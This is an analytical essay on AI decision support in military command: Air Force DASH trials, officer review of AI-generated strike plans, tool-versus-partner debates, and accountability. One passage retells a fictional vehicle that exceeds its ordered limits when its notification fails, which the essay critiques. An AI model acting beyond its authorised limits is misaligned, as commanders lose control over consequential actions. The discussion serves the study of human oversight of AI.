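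Checking solutions could take much longer than generating them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The software ranked its solutions, so in practice the officer would look only at the top few, and the quality of the ranking would matter far more than the number of solutions.

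Claude also warned that not all of the AI's plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he expected to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans were viable. That mistake is hard to spot without knowing how the sensor performs in cloud, and the officers did not know all the equipment in the scenario, which included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks.

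The gap in the officers' knowledge is also the best argument for the software. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft. A space-based sensor might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. Software that suggests such an option can improve a plan even if the officer makes every decision, but an officer who has never used a satellite would find it hard to notice when the software has chosen the wrong one.

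DASH-2 ended with a comparison of speed, quantity and quality between people alone and people with software. The U.S. Department of War says the tools sped up decisions but gives no quality score for people and software together.

### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce complete courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and routes. The problems ranged from standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike, to more obscure tasks, such as protecting a Navy vessel that had broken down and was drifting.

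People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. She gives no figure for the other tools. To show synergy, a person working with the best tool would have to score above the 97 per cent it achieved alone.

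Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour and worked with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they knew. They and the software got the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, but the operators forgot or misremembered parts of them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

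Before timing began, the winning software's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. The 97 per cent is therefore partly the result of human work. It would be fairer to give the operators the tidied data as well. The test could also be made harder by changing the data halfway through and measuring how soon the software could use the new version.

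Even with those qualifications, DASH-3 counts against the National Academies' expectation. The committee thought AI would be weakest on complex, unfamiliar problems, but when DASH-3 posed such problems, it was the people who struggled. The expectation was sensible in 2022, but it no longer works as a general reason for keeping an officer in the planning process.

It is hard to predict from the earlier experiments how people and software would have done together. The AI was much better than the people, and in such cases pairs usually did worse than the AI alone. But writing a plan is a creation task, and pairs tended to gain on those. One of the operators, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described using the software for a creation task. She said some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a starting point to build from. This appears to mean that they were mostly finished, not that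 80 per cent of them were valid. An officer who instead picks one of ten finished plans is doing a decision task, even with the same software.

### How a good reviewer can make good plans worse

Suppose an officer reviews every plan from a tool as good as the best one in DASH-3. The officer catches 80 per cent of the bad plans, wrongly rejects only 5 per cent of the good ones, and replaces each rejected plan with a new one that has a 48 per cent chance of being valid. The catch rate and the rejection rate are invented, but they describe a fairly good reviewer. Out of 10,000 plans:

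| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plans | 9,700 | 300 |
| Plans the officer keeps | 9,215 | 60 |
| The officer's 725 replacements | 348 | 377 |
| Final plans | 9,563 | 437 |

The pair scores about 95.6 per cent, so synergy is minus 1.4 points. The officer catches 240 bad plans but also rejects 485 good ones, which is only 5 per cent of the good plans, and more than half of the replacements fail.

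Catching those 240 bad plans gains about 115 valid ones, because 48 per cent of the replacements work. Each good plan wrongly rejected loses 0.52 valid plans on average. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the officer wrongly rejects fewer than about 2.3 per cent of the good plans. Even if the officer caught every bad plan, that limit would rise only to about 2.9 per cent.

The general condition for the review to help is

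(1 − a) × c × r > a × w × (1 − r)

where *a* is the share of the AI's plans that are valid, *c* the share of bad plans that the officer catches, *w* the share of good plans wrongly rejected, and *r* the share of replacements that are valid. The left side is what the review gains and the right side is what it loses. When the replacements are as good as the AI's original plans, so that *r* equals *a*, the condition shrinks to *c* > *w*. The officer then only has to be more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one.

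This explains why the same officer could have been valuable in DASH-2. If the software and the officer each produced valid plans 70 per cent of the time, a reviewer with the same catch and rejection rates would raise the share of valid plans to almost 86 per cent. As the AI gets better than the person, the same reviewer starts to lower that share instead.

It also suggests that the team could do better if the officer asked the AI for another plan instead of writing the replacement. If 97 per cent of the new plans are valid too, the final score is about 99.2 per cent, and synergy is plus 2.2 points with no improvement in the officer's judgement. The assumption is optimistic, because a tool that got a problem wrong may well get it wrong again. But the software in these trials produces many plans in under a minute, so an officer could ask for one that differs in the part that looked wrong. This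 arithmetic gives some support to Kasparov's view that the process matters more than the strength of the players.

### What a valid plan can leave out

All of this assumes that an officer's job is to judge validity, but a tactically valid plan can still be pointless or unlawful. In the major's case, a strike on the fuel depot might have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a safe route, but achieve nothing because the launchers had filled their tanks the day before. A strike on the launchers might succeed but kill so many people in the village that it would be unlawful, since the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

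An officer who refused either of them for the right reason would be recorded in the table as having wrongly rejected a good plan. All valid plans also score the same, even if one risks two aircraft and another risks ten.

The Air Force does consider these questions. In DASH-1 the software was supposed to find actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, and in DASH-3 a plan was supposed to fit the commander's intent. But Henley does not explain how anyone scored a plan for intent or law, or whether a single failure on either made it invalid. A test of synergy would be better if the assessors published separate scores for whether a plan would work, whether it served the purpose and whether it was lawful, because the software alone might score higher on the first while the pair scored higher on the other two.

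### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined its three kinds of software into one process in a trial called MASH, where the M stands for "multi". One company's software identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the full courses of action. Members of the Space Force took part alongside airmen for the first time.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He was describing people and software working together, and the gain is substantial if it is typical, but the account comes from one officer and does not include how many of the five or six were right. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still going on and that early trends showed much faster decisions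 (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The quality of each tool matters more when tools are joined together. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. A person who checks the first step could stop a mistake before the later steps build on it, whereas someone who sees only the finished plan would have to work backwards to find it. MASH was a chance to compare the two arrangements, but no published account mentions doing so.

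The crews in MASH also evaluated the software. They pointed out mistakes in its logic, and the programmers sitting directly behind them changed it. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, saw a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans in the second week. By then the programmers had improved the software and the crews had learned to use it. The sprints therefore come close to mutual adaptation, but the software needs a programmer in the room to adapt it, and a crew at war would probably not have one.

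Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew and a better measuring system than in the earlier trials. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that software from the laboratory assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Frost concluded that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) adds that workload data supported the finding that airmen and Space Force personnel face the same difficulties, but neither article gives a score.

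After five trials, the Air Force has published how fast people and software are together and how often each is right alone, but not how often they are right together. It may well have that data, since it has compared aided and unaided runs from the beginning. The task is also getting harder to score. Ohlund said the July trial focused on game theory, with ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer, and a percentage of valid plans means less when several defensible plans involve different sacrifices.

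### Co-learning in a simulation

DASH improves software over two weeks, whereas *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposed a system in which an officer and an AI would keep learning from each other during operations. The AI would explain its reasoning and its uncertainty, the officer would correct it, and the AI's authority would rise or fall as the situation changed. This proposal is closer to symbiosis than anything in the Air Force trials.

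Their model follows six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, how far the two share a picture of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. An equation for each sets how fast it changes. For the AI's authority, it is

rate of change of authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared picture − k₃ × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools tried the model on an invented case. A planner and an AI have an hour to decide whether to disable a coastal city's air-defence network with a cyberattack. The attack might also cut off data links that hospitals depend on. They set trust at 0.40 (with a weight of 0.45), the shared picture at 0.25 (weight 0.35) and uncertainty at 0.35 (weight 0.25). The AI's authority starts to rise at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18.

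For about half an hour in the simulation, the planner and the AI both improve and the AI gains authority. Then trust and the AI's authority both collapse. The model's score for proportionality, which weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, is positive for only 44 per cent of the simulated hour, so the planners would have to delay the attack, change it or call it off.

Maathuis and Cools regard this as evidence that the model is effective, but no person or working AI took part. The simulation's results follow from the equations and from numbers they chose. Some of the equations are also questionable. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, yet disabling an air-defence network brings the same advantage whoever planned it. The workload equation, as printed, subtracts the share of work that the person still does by hand, so giving the AI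 more authority would make the person's workload grow faster, the opposite of the effect they describe.

A 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues tested real people working with a robot in a simulated search and rescue. Structured co-learning helped people understand the robot better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better. This result is awkward for the co-learning proposal, which treats better mutual understanding as a route to better decisions. Understanding may take longer to improve performance than one experiment allows, or the robot may have been too limited for the extra understanding to help much.

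### Testing the exchange itself

In a 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal, Myke Cohen argued that trustworthiness belongs to people and AI together, and he proposed testing them together. Developers mostly evaluate a model by itself on benchmarks, which seldom show how its errors combine with a person's biases. Cohen wants evaluators to measure how people and AI interpret each other's contributions, how quickly they detect and correct mistakes in reasoning, and how the quality of their decisions changes as they keep working together.

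Measurements like these would replace the invented figures in the calculation about the reviewing officer. If researchers logged every plan that an officer accepted, rejected or changed, and later judged whether each decision was right, they would have the actual rates of caught mistakes and wrongful rejections. They could also see whether officers catch fewer mistakes on the third day than on the first, which an average score would hide.

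Cohen acknowledges the main objection, which is that realistic experiments with people are expensive and lag far behind the models. A developer might replace a tool twice before an officer finishes testing the first version. Cohen therefore suggests working out how much a model has to improve before it is likely to change how people decide with it, and testing with people only when a model has improved that much. For example, raising the validity of the AI's plans from 70 to 97 per cent reverses the effect of the officer's review, but raising it to 75 per cent does not.

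Cohen also points to simulations of human-AI teams, which DARPA has explored to do some of this work more cheaply. The simulations could help researchers choose which experiments to run but could not replace the experiments, because a simulated officer makes only the mistakes its designer thought of.

Measurements of how people and machines interact also cannot replace a score for the final result. In the search-and-rescue experiment, an evaluator who looked only at how well people understood the robot would have judged co-learning a success. Cohen presents the DASH sprints as a model for bringing developers and researchers together, and the software from July 2026 already records runs with and without the tools. To measure synergy, the Air Force would also have to score the tools alone on the same problems and have assessors judge all the plans without knowing who or what wrote each one.

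## Whether AI can be a partner in command, 2007–2026

A full set of scores from the Air Force's trials would show whether officers and software plan better together, but not whether the software is a partner. A laser rangefinder also helps a surveyor measure better, but it is still considered an instrument. The difference matters to a commander because people check an instrument differently from how they listen to a colleague, and because somebody has to be accountable for the result.

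### What human teammates share

Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who studied how people respond to computers, did well-known work on both sides of the question. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 people work with a computer in a laboratory and told some of them that they and the computer were interdependent. These people came to see the computer as a teammate, were more open to its influence, and went along with its information more. Sharing only a team identity with the computer had no such effect.

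In 2007 Nass and a student, Victoria Groom, argued that robots would nevertheless fail as teammates. Members of a good human team have mental models of what the others know and will do next. When one soldier stops to reload, another covers the gap without a word. Each member also has a sense of self, and so can put the team's needs ahead of their own. Groom and Nass thought that a robot without mental models or a sense of self would prove untrustworthy and that people would reject it.

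Both conclusions can be true, since the experiment measured how people treat a computer and the later argument concerns what a robot can do in return. Together they suggest a risk that a person may defer to a machine because it feels like a teammate, even though it lacks the qualities that make deferring to a teammate sensible.

Language models have weakened the part of the argument about mental models. They can now restate a commander's aim, point out an ambiguity and guess what the commander will ask next. Evaluators can measure how often these guesses are right without settling whether the software has a mental model in the full sense. The part about a sense of self is much harder to test.

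### Tools that a person can answer for

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has argued against partnership with machines since 1997, when he debated the future of computing with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. Shneiderman (2021) blames designs that start from machine autonomy for stock market flash crashes, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the deadly missile failures of the Iraq war.

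He proposes "supertools" instead, which combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A modern camera, for example, does a great deal automatically, but the photographer still gets the picture they want. The older ten-level scale cannot describe such tools, because on that scale the computer's share grows only as the person's shrinks.

Shneiderman thinks the approach suits armed forces especially well because they depend on responsibility within a chain of command. In a chapter of *Human-Centered AI*, reprinted in *Hitting the Books*, he points out that computers are never liable or accountable. Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon with plenty of automation, but he was in charge, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. The chapter approvingly quotes Groom and Nass's verdict that "robots fail as teammates."

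His other objection, about engineering, is that designers who copy human teammates may waste what computers do best. One team programmed a rescue robot to describe its camera's view in text messages, although the operator could have learned more, and faster, from the picture. The major choosing among strike plans might likewise learn more from a map of the roads that can bear the launchers' transporter than from a paragraph describing them.

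*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of this debate, reports that critics mainly accuse Shneiderman's side of assuming that a teammate of humans must be like a human. A machine, like a sniffer dog, could work with people on a problem that neither could solve alone, and do so without imitating a person. Shneiderman partly concedes the point. He doesn't mind users calling their computers teammates, and objects mainly to designers who take the word as a guide to what they should build.

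Tong reads Shneiderman as refuting Licklider's idea of the computer as a colleague and as completing Engelbart's idea of augmentation. Shneiderman is closer to Licklider than this suggests, because Licklider also left the goals and the final judgement to the person. They differ in that Licklider wanted a computer that would expose flaws its user had not expected, while Shneiderman wants one whose behaviour the user can predict. An officer might reasonably want both surprising objections and predictable actions, and the same program could provide both if it had no power to act on its objections.

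Predictability is a hard standard for language models to meet, however. Shneiderman holds that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the outcome. A language model can return different plans for the same request, and the user can't easily tell which facts it has left out. By this standard, the major's software is a poor tool as well as a doubtful partner. Shneiderman also wants every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would help investigators after a bad strike but would not help the major prevent one.

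### What mutual partnership would require

Together, these objections form an argument that AI cannot be a mutual partner because it meets none of three conditions. Under this argument, partners must have interests, so that each can gain or lose by the partnership, and they must share a goal. They must also be able to answer to each other, by giving reasons for what they did and accepting blame when it goes wrong.

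Planning software has no obvious interest in how a strike turns out. If the plan fails, soldiers may die and the officer responsible may face an inquiry, while the software runs as before. People with something to lose often keep looking for mistakes after the job is done. Developers could provide some of the same checking by making the software review its plans every ten minutes, but it would still have no stake in the result. The relationship would not be mutual like the one between a fig tree and its wasp, in which the tree knows nothing of the wasp but leaves fewer seeds without it.

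Symbiosis does not require a shared goal, as the fig tree and the wasp show, but teamwork usually does. Suppose the major wants to keep the launchers from crossing the river, and has told the software to rank plans by their chance of destroying the launchers. The two aims match until a report suggests that the launchers beside the village are decoys. Anyone who shared the major's goal would then look for the real launchers, but a program that follows only its instructions would keep ranking strikes against the decoys.

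A capable language model may well detect that an order no longer serves its stated purpose. Evaluators can therefore test whether software shares a goal in this practical sense. They could write such orders and record whether the software follows the order, follows the purpose or asks.

The premise about answerability holds up best, at least for command. Software can produce reasons, but no court can try it, and relieving it of duty would not punish it. *Meaningful Human Command* quotes Australian military doctrine, which separates what a commander does, such as deciding and leading, from what a commander has, which includes accountability. Software can do part of the deciding but cannot be accountable, so AI cannot be a full partner in command. That leaves open whether it can be a partner in thinking, which is what Licklider had in mind.

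Some supporters of teaming require much less of a partner. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, which criticises Shneiderman, describes machines that cooperate with people on interdependent problems, and doesn't mention interests or blame. Interdependence of this kind is too broad to define a partner, because a signaller and a radio also depend on each other. The signaller needs the radio to report, and the radio needs the signaller to tune it and change its battery.

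It may still be enough for the other claims about symbiosis. A pair can outperform its better member even if they don't both care about the result. It is also enough to make people feel they belong to a team, as Nass and colleagues found, and this feeling has consequences even if it is unwarranted.

### What experimenters have called a team

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments on human-AI teaming by how the team members worked together. They started from a definition that requires the AI to act as a team member with unique and complementary abilities. Five arrangements accounted for 42 of the experiments, and the other 12 used rarer combinations.

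| Type of team | How it works | Studies | Under a strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One AI gives advice, then one person decides | 18 | Fails, because the AI is hard to tell from a tool |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different jobs work closely together | 11 | Passes |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI need each other to finish, with one in charge | 6 | Passes |
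| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | 4 | Fails, because neither has a unique role |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | 3 | Fails, for the same reason |

A strict definition would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 per cent. A third of the studies are of the assistant type, less than the "nearly half" that *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* attributes to the same review.

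Part of this result is the fault of the definition rather than the experiments, since two riflemen who can swap jobs would fail it too, and nobody doubts that they are on the same team. The 18 assistant studies are a more serious problem. In a typical one, the AI suggests a label for a picture and the person accepts or rejects it. The person could do the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli could find nothing in the AI's role that clearly made it more than a tool. They also doubt that lessons about sharing the lead from a pair playing a football video game apply to a person checking an AI's labels.

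People managed the AI in 20 of the studies, and the AI managed others in only two. A person and an AI never had to negotiate from opposing positions. That is a large gap for research on command, where a good staff officer sometimes has to tell the commander that a plan won't work and keep saying so. An experimenter could study such disagreement by giving the AI a document, unseen by the officer, that undermines the officer's favourite plan, then recording whether the AI objects, whether it gives way under pressure and whether the officer changes the plan.

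### The handler and the dog

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) looks for a role for AI between tool and colleague. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he proposes that people who work with opaque military AI should see themselves as its handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog's handler can't see into its mind or be certain what it will do. Armies still give dogs dangerous work, because the handler has trained with the dog, has a feel for when it is about to misbehave and takes responsibility for letting it off the leash.

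Wood begins with trust, which he thinks policy documents treat too simply. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates performance trust (confidence that something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (confidence that it is ethical and sincere). One targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time without checking for civilians, while another hits them less often because it holds back when civilians are near. Asking which is more trustworthy gets no useful answer, because the first is more reliable and the second more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission, since a lethal drone that an army at war trusts completely could be useless to peacekeepers.

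On this account, trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about the causes of animal behavior. Wood doubts that explanations can replace this familiarity. A system that explains everything will sometimes give explanations its user can see are wrong, and it may then lose more trust than a system that explains nothing. But he accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well.

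The most practical part of the proposal is the work handlers would do to become familiar with the AI. They would join it while its developers were still training it, learn what data it had been trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. They would go with it into the field and afterwards help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood compares two Labradors told to fetch. The one trained for hunting bolts past every obstacle, while the guide dog looks after its owner first. Both dogs obey, but only someone who knows how they were trained can predict how differently they will behave.

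Wood credits the centaur, Scharre's image of human-machine teams, with improving the debate, but objects that it fuses human and machine into one body. This makes the AI look like an extension of the person. The greatest worry about military AI is that it will do something its operator did not intend, and the image hides that possibility. The image also suggests that the person controls the machine from moment to moment, when the job may be closer to directing it and watching for trouble.

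He also describes limits to the comparison with dogs. Many weapons may run the same AI, so one fault could spread across all of them, whereas one frightened dog is a local problem. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, but an AI may fail because of a programming error, electronic interference or training data that an enemy has poisoned, so a handler has to watch for different signs. It's also unclear what sincerity, which a dog can have, would be in an AI.

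Soldiers' attachment to their robots is another difficulty, because armies want expendable machines. Wood cites press reports from more than 15 years ago about bomb-disposal soldiers. One, in tears, brought in a wrecked robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover one. These soldiers grew attached to their robots, whereas Groom and Nass expected people to reject them. Wood suggests teaming a handler with an AI program that the army can move from vehicle to vehicle, so that losing a vehicle does not mean losing the AI.

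That solution and the rest of the proposal depend on the program staying the same. A dog changes slowly, but a developer can replace a language model overnight with one that makes different mistakes. A handler's feel for the old version may then be worse than none, because it gives the handler misplaced confidence. A handler can also see tension in a dog's body, whereas a language model can write just as fluently when its answer is wrong. Armies could measure how much a handler's feel helps by asking handlers to predict which of a hundred tasks the AI will fail, then comparing their predictions with those of officers who have only read the test results. They would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

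The analogy fits some systems better than others. *Meaningful Human Command* imagines a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk of its training makes it give extra weight to familiar data when it chooses a beacon to follow. The soldiers take this for loyalty and begin to treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog. Someone who thinks of it as a dog would predict its behaviour correctly until another beacon sent out more familiar data.

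Wood ends close to the language of partnership, arguing that people should see these systems as collaborators whether or not the systems really are agents. He worries that someone who thinks of an unpredictable system as a hammer may use it carelessly. The handler remains in charge and takes the blame. But Nass and colleagues found that people who felt they were in a team with a computer went along with it more. If that holds for handlers, seeing the system as a collaborator could make them more credulous, although Wood recommends it to make them careful. Calling the system a "dog" may guard against this better than calling it a "collaborator", because few people think a dog can judge a plan.

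### From control to command

Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Hussein Abbass would give some machines a role closer to that of a junior officer. In *Meaningful Human Command* they criticize meaningful human control, the idea that has dominated debates about autonomous weapons. Definitions vary, but most require that the operator has enough training and information to make good decisions, that the operator can step in and has time to do so, that the system is predictable and reliable, and that somebody is accountable for the system from design to disposal.

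Human intervention requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and it takes time, which automation was meant to save. Hepworth and colleagues propose managing machines through mission command, as many Western armies already say they manage people. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea, in which a commander sets out in advance what a system may do, much as a patient might do for medical treatment.

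They illustrate the proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The first is fast but exposed. The second runs under trees, where debris may block the way. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and might exhaust the vehicle's batteries. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

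On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, adding 2 or 3 per cent to the journey time. This is within its limits, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour would add 7 per cent. On a 40-minute journey, that would be 2 minutes 48 seconds, which is 48 seconds over the limit. The vehicle sends its message, but the message fails because the vehicle has entered a dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

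A good human driver would probably have done the same, as the story is meant to show, but the story is persuasive largely because it ends well. If the detour had led past an enemy position, the vehicle would have made the same choice on the same information, and the commander's approval would have come too late to matter. The order required a message but did not cover what to do if the message failed. Mission command shifts the person's influence from the moment of decision to the writing of the order, so the machine decides whatever the order leaves open.

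An evaluator could turn the same story into a test by running the vehicle's software through the fallen-tree scenario a thousand times, varying the casualty's condition, the length of the detour and the risk of discovery. Experienced officers would judge the choices without knowing whether software or a human driver had made them. This would show how closely the software's choices match the officers' interpretation of "save the life, maintain cover and avoid delay". It would probably also show that officers disagree with one another about the choices of both software and human drivers.

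Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, who asked which principles of mission command a machine could meet. Bunker answered "Yes and No" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "Yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Their vehicle is fictional, so it can illustrate these abilities without being evidence that a real one has them. They acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, with questionnaires, and that nobody has defined or measured it on the machine side.

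They agree with Bunker that the answer on mutual trust is "No", because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in it. This may not matter much for one evacuation. In a longer campaign, a human subordinate who trusts the commander will report a mistake early, expecting a fair hearing. A machine could report mistakes without trust if its developers had made it do so and checked that it does.

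Both assessments also answer "Yes" on whether machines can accept risk, because machines can calculate it and act. This is a weak sense of acceptance, since the vehicle estimated the risk but the commander accepted it and the unconscious soldier bore it.

### Influence without blame

Much military AI affects decisions without anyone delegating anything to it. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that agency, the capacity to decide and act, becomes distributed when people work with AI. It arises from how the officer and the software interact, rather than belonging to either one.

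In the major's case, the software might generate 40 plans and display the best three. The major chooses one freely, but the software has already removed 37. The developers chose what "best" means, perhaps years earlier, and other people labelled the data the software learned from. It would be misleading to attribute the whole decision to either the major or the software.

Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias all push towards the machine end. She suggests that armed forces map their own practices along the spectrum and decide which are acceptable. Leaving more to the machine may be less of a problem when it is sorting data than when it is nominating targets. The spectrum has no units, so two staffs could place the same practice differently. One rough measure would be how often officers choose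 a plan other than the first one the software lists, and whether this changes when the software lists a worse plan first.

This kind of agency falls well short of partnership. Bode draws on a tradition in sociology in which anything that takes part in a process, human or not, has some agency. In that sense, a fallen tree that blocks a road has agency. The account is useful for identifying influence that an organisation chart doesn't show, but having influence doesn't mean the software has interests or is answerable.

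Bode borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person can end up worse off. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a human-machine system, the nearest person may absorb the blame for a decision he or she had little power to change. If a major has 30 seconds to approve a plan, and it kills civilians because the software left out a report, an inquiry may blame the major for approving it.

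Wood's handler has the same problem. Naming one responsible person formally closes the gap in responsibility, but it is fair only if the handler could have foreseen the failure or refused the task. Wood gives handlers the right to refuse and a say in retraining. A commander who wants the blame to be fair has to protect those rights even when time is short and they are hardest to honor.

Similar doubts apply outside the armed forces. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. They distinguish two meanings of the phrase. A colleague who copies you into an email keeps you in the loop but expects nothing from you. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send information and instructions come back, so a person in the loop can change what the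 machine does. Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase wrongly reassures people that a human can control them.

Wilson and colleagues extend the complaint to one of Shneiderman's slogans, "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", which puts people back at the centre but keeps the misleading loop. Their criticism is about oversight and bears on partnership only indirectly, but their remedy applies to both. They want anyone who mentions a human in the loop to say what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. A sponsor who calls software a partner could likewise say what it does that the same software would not do as a tool. Wilson and colleagues also point out that deployed decision systems mostly apply what they learned before anyone used them. It would be hard to support a claim that such a system and its users adapt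 to each other.

### Maven and the commander's intuition

NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources for the alliance's military headquarters. The declaration indicates that the system is ready for use, but not whether commanders make better decisions with it or how they would perform without it.

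Bode distinguishes descriptive uses of such decision support, which gather and present data, from predictive uses, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive uses, which recommend what to do. A headquarters that uses Maven only to see everything on one screen has something close to the financial data terminals that Shneiderman admires, for which more than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year. Traders do not need those terminals to be partners, but software that recommends what to do takes part in the decision.

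*Meaningful Human Command* notes that even a display that recommends nothing can shape a decision. If a system shows only vehicles that it has identified with at least 80 per cent confidence, a commander may see an empty road and not know that the system has identified ten vehicles there with 75 per cent confidence. The threshold may be a good one, but someone other than the commander probably set it.

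With AI, staff can likely spend less time collecting reports and compare more options, and the Air Force trials suggest that software can draft plans far faster than people. A 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, cited in *Meaningful Human Command*, found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. The study did not measure how either kind of team would perform.

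One argument to weigh against these gains, made in November 2026, is that AI support erodes commanders' intuition, meaning their ability to sense that something is wrong before they can say why. A commander who has read thousands of raw reports may notice that a sector is unusually quiet, while one who has always read summaries may never have seen what ordinary quiet looks like.

Loss of practice is a plausible mechanism, and Bainbridge described it in 1983. But the evidence is weaker than the reasoning, and much of it concerns something other than lost skill. People in Endsley and Kaber's experiment could have recovered poorly from failures because they were inattentive, and the same people might have done well after a minute's warning. Horowitz and Kahn measured deference to advice. Hu-Bolz and Stovold did model lost skill, but only in simulated users.

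The closest evidence in this history is from 1951, when Fitts and colleagues described air traffic control assistants who could no longer learn the controller's job by watching. These assistants had never acquired the skill, and the same could happen to officers in a headquarters. A general with 30 years' experience may keep good judgement through several years of using Maven, while the captains who will replace that general learn to command from its screens, so tests of today's commanders would miss the problem.

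None of these works followed commanders before and after they began to use AI, so the claim about their intuition remains a prediction. Testing it would be awkward but possible. Two groups of captains could spend a year on the same exercises, one with AI support throughout and the other without it for a third of the time. Both would then work from raw reports, some containing a hidden threat, and assessors would record who noticed it and how early. The second group would have to do clearly better to justify its slower work without AI.

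Such a test might also show that commanders' intuition was weaker to begin with than people assume. Intuition improves with quick, accurate feedback, and commanders get little of it. Major wars are rare, exercises follow scripts, and a commander may never learn that a hunch was wrong. If experienced commanders also failed to spot the hidden threat, anyone claiming that AI erodes this skill would need better evidence that commanders had it.

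Working with AI could also build a new kind of intuition. Wood expects handlers to develop a gut feeling for when their system is about to fail, as tank commanders do for their vehicles. A commander might gain this feeling for the software while losing the older one for the battlefield, and on most days would not notice the loss. It would become apparent when the software was working normally but the enemy did something that was not in its data.
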